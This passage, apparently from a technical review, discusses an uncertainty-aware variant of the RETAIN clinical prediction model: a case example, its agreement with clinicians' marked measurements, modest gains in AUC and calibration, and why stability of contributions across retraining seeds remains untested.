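For one intensive care patient, mechanical ventilation and a fall in consciousness score from 15 to 10 had large contributions with little spread. A physician considered both important. The contributions of heart rate, which was slightly below normal, and urine output, which was missing its previous reading, had a wide spread. Ordinary RETAIN emphasized normal blood pressure readings.

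Heo and colleagues also compared the measurements each model selected with those that clinicians had marked as meaningful for a small group of patients. Their model selected 87% of the marked measurements and correctly left out 82% of the others, compared with 75% and 68% for RETAIN. This makes their model's explanations more plausible to clinicians, but the comparison doesn't test whether they are more faithful.

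The predictions improved modestly. For deaths in intensive care, the AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.783, each with a reported uncertainty of 0.02. Calibration improved more clearly, with the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy falling from 7.2 to 4.2 percentage points.

The ranges describe variation within one trained model, which can be much smaller than variation between models. If nearly all the contribution comes from dysrhythmia in one training run and from valve disease in another, the range around each run's estimate can still be narrow. A narrow range therefore doesn't show that a contribution would be similar after retraining.

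A literature search found no study that compares ω across training runs of RETAIN. Such a study would take little time, since one run on the heart failure data took about five and a half minutes. Researchers could train ten copies with different seeds, calculate ω for the same test patients, and count how often the top code changes. They could also check whether the total for a group of related heart codes varies less between copies than the individual contributions do. Comparing β directly would not work, because the signs of its coordinates are arbitrary.

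Averaging the ten copies could also produce a more stable chart. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found that averaging ten networks raised the τ between repeated runs from 0.931 to 0.980 for emergency admissions. They averaged the predicted probabilities, but with RETAIN it would be better to average the log-odds, because the codes' average contributions and the average intercept would then add up exactly to the combined model's log-odds.
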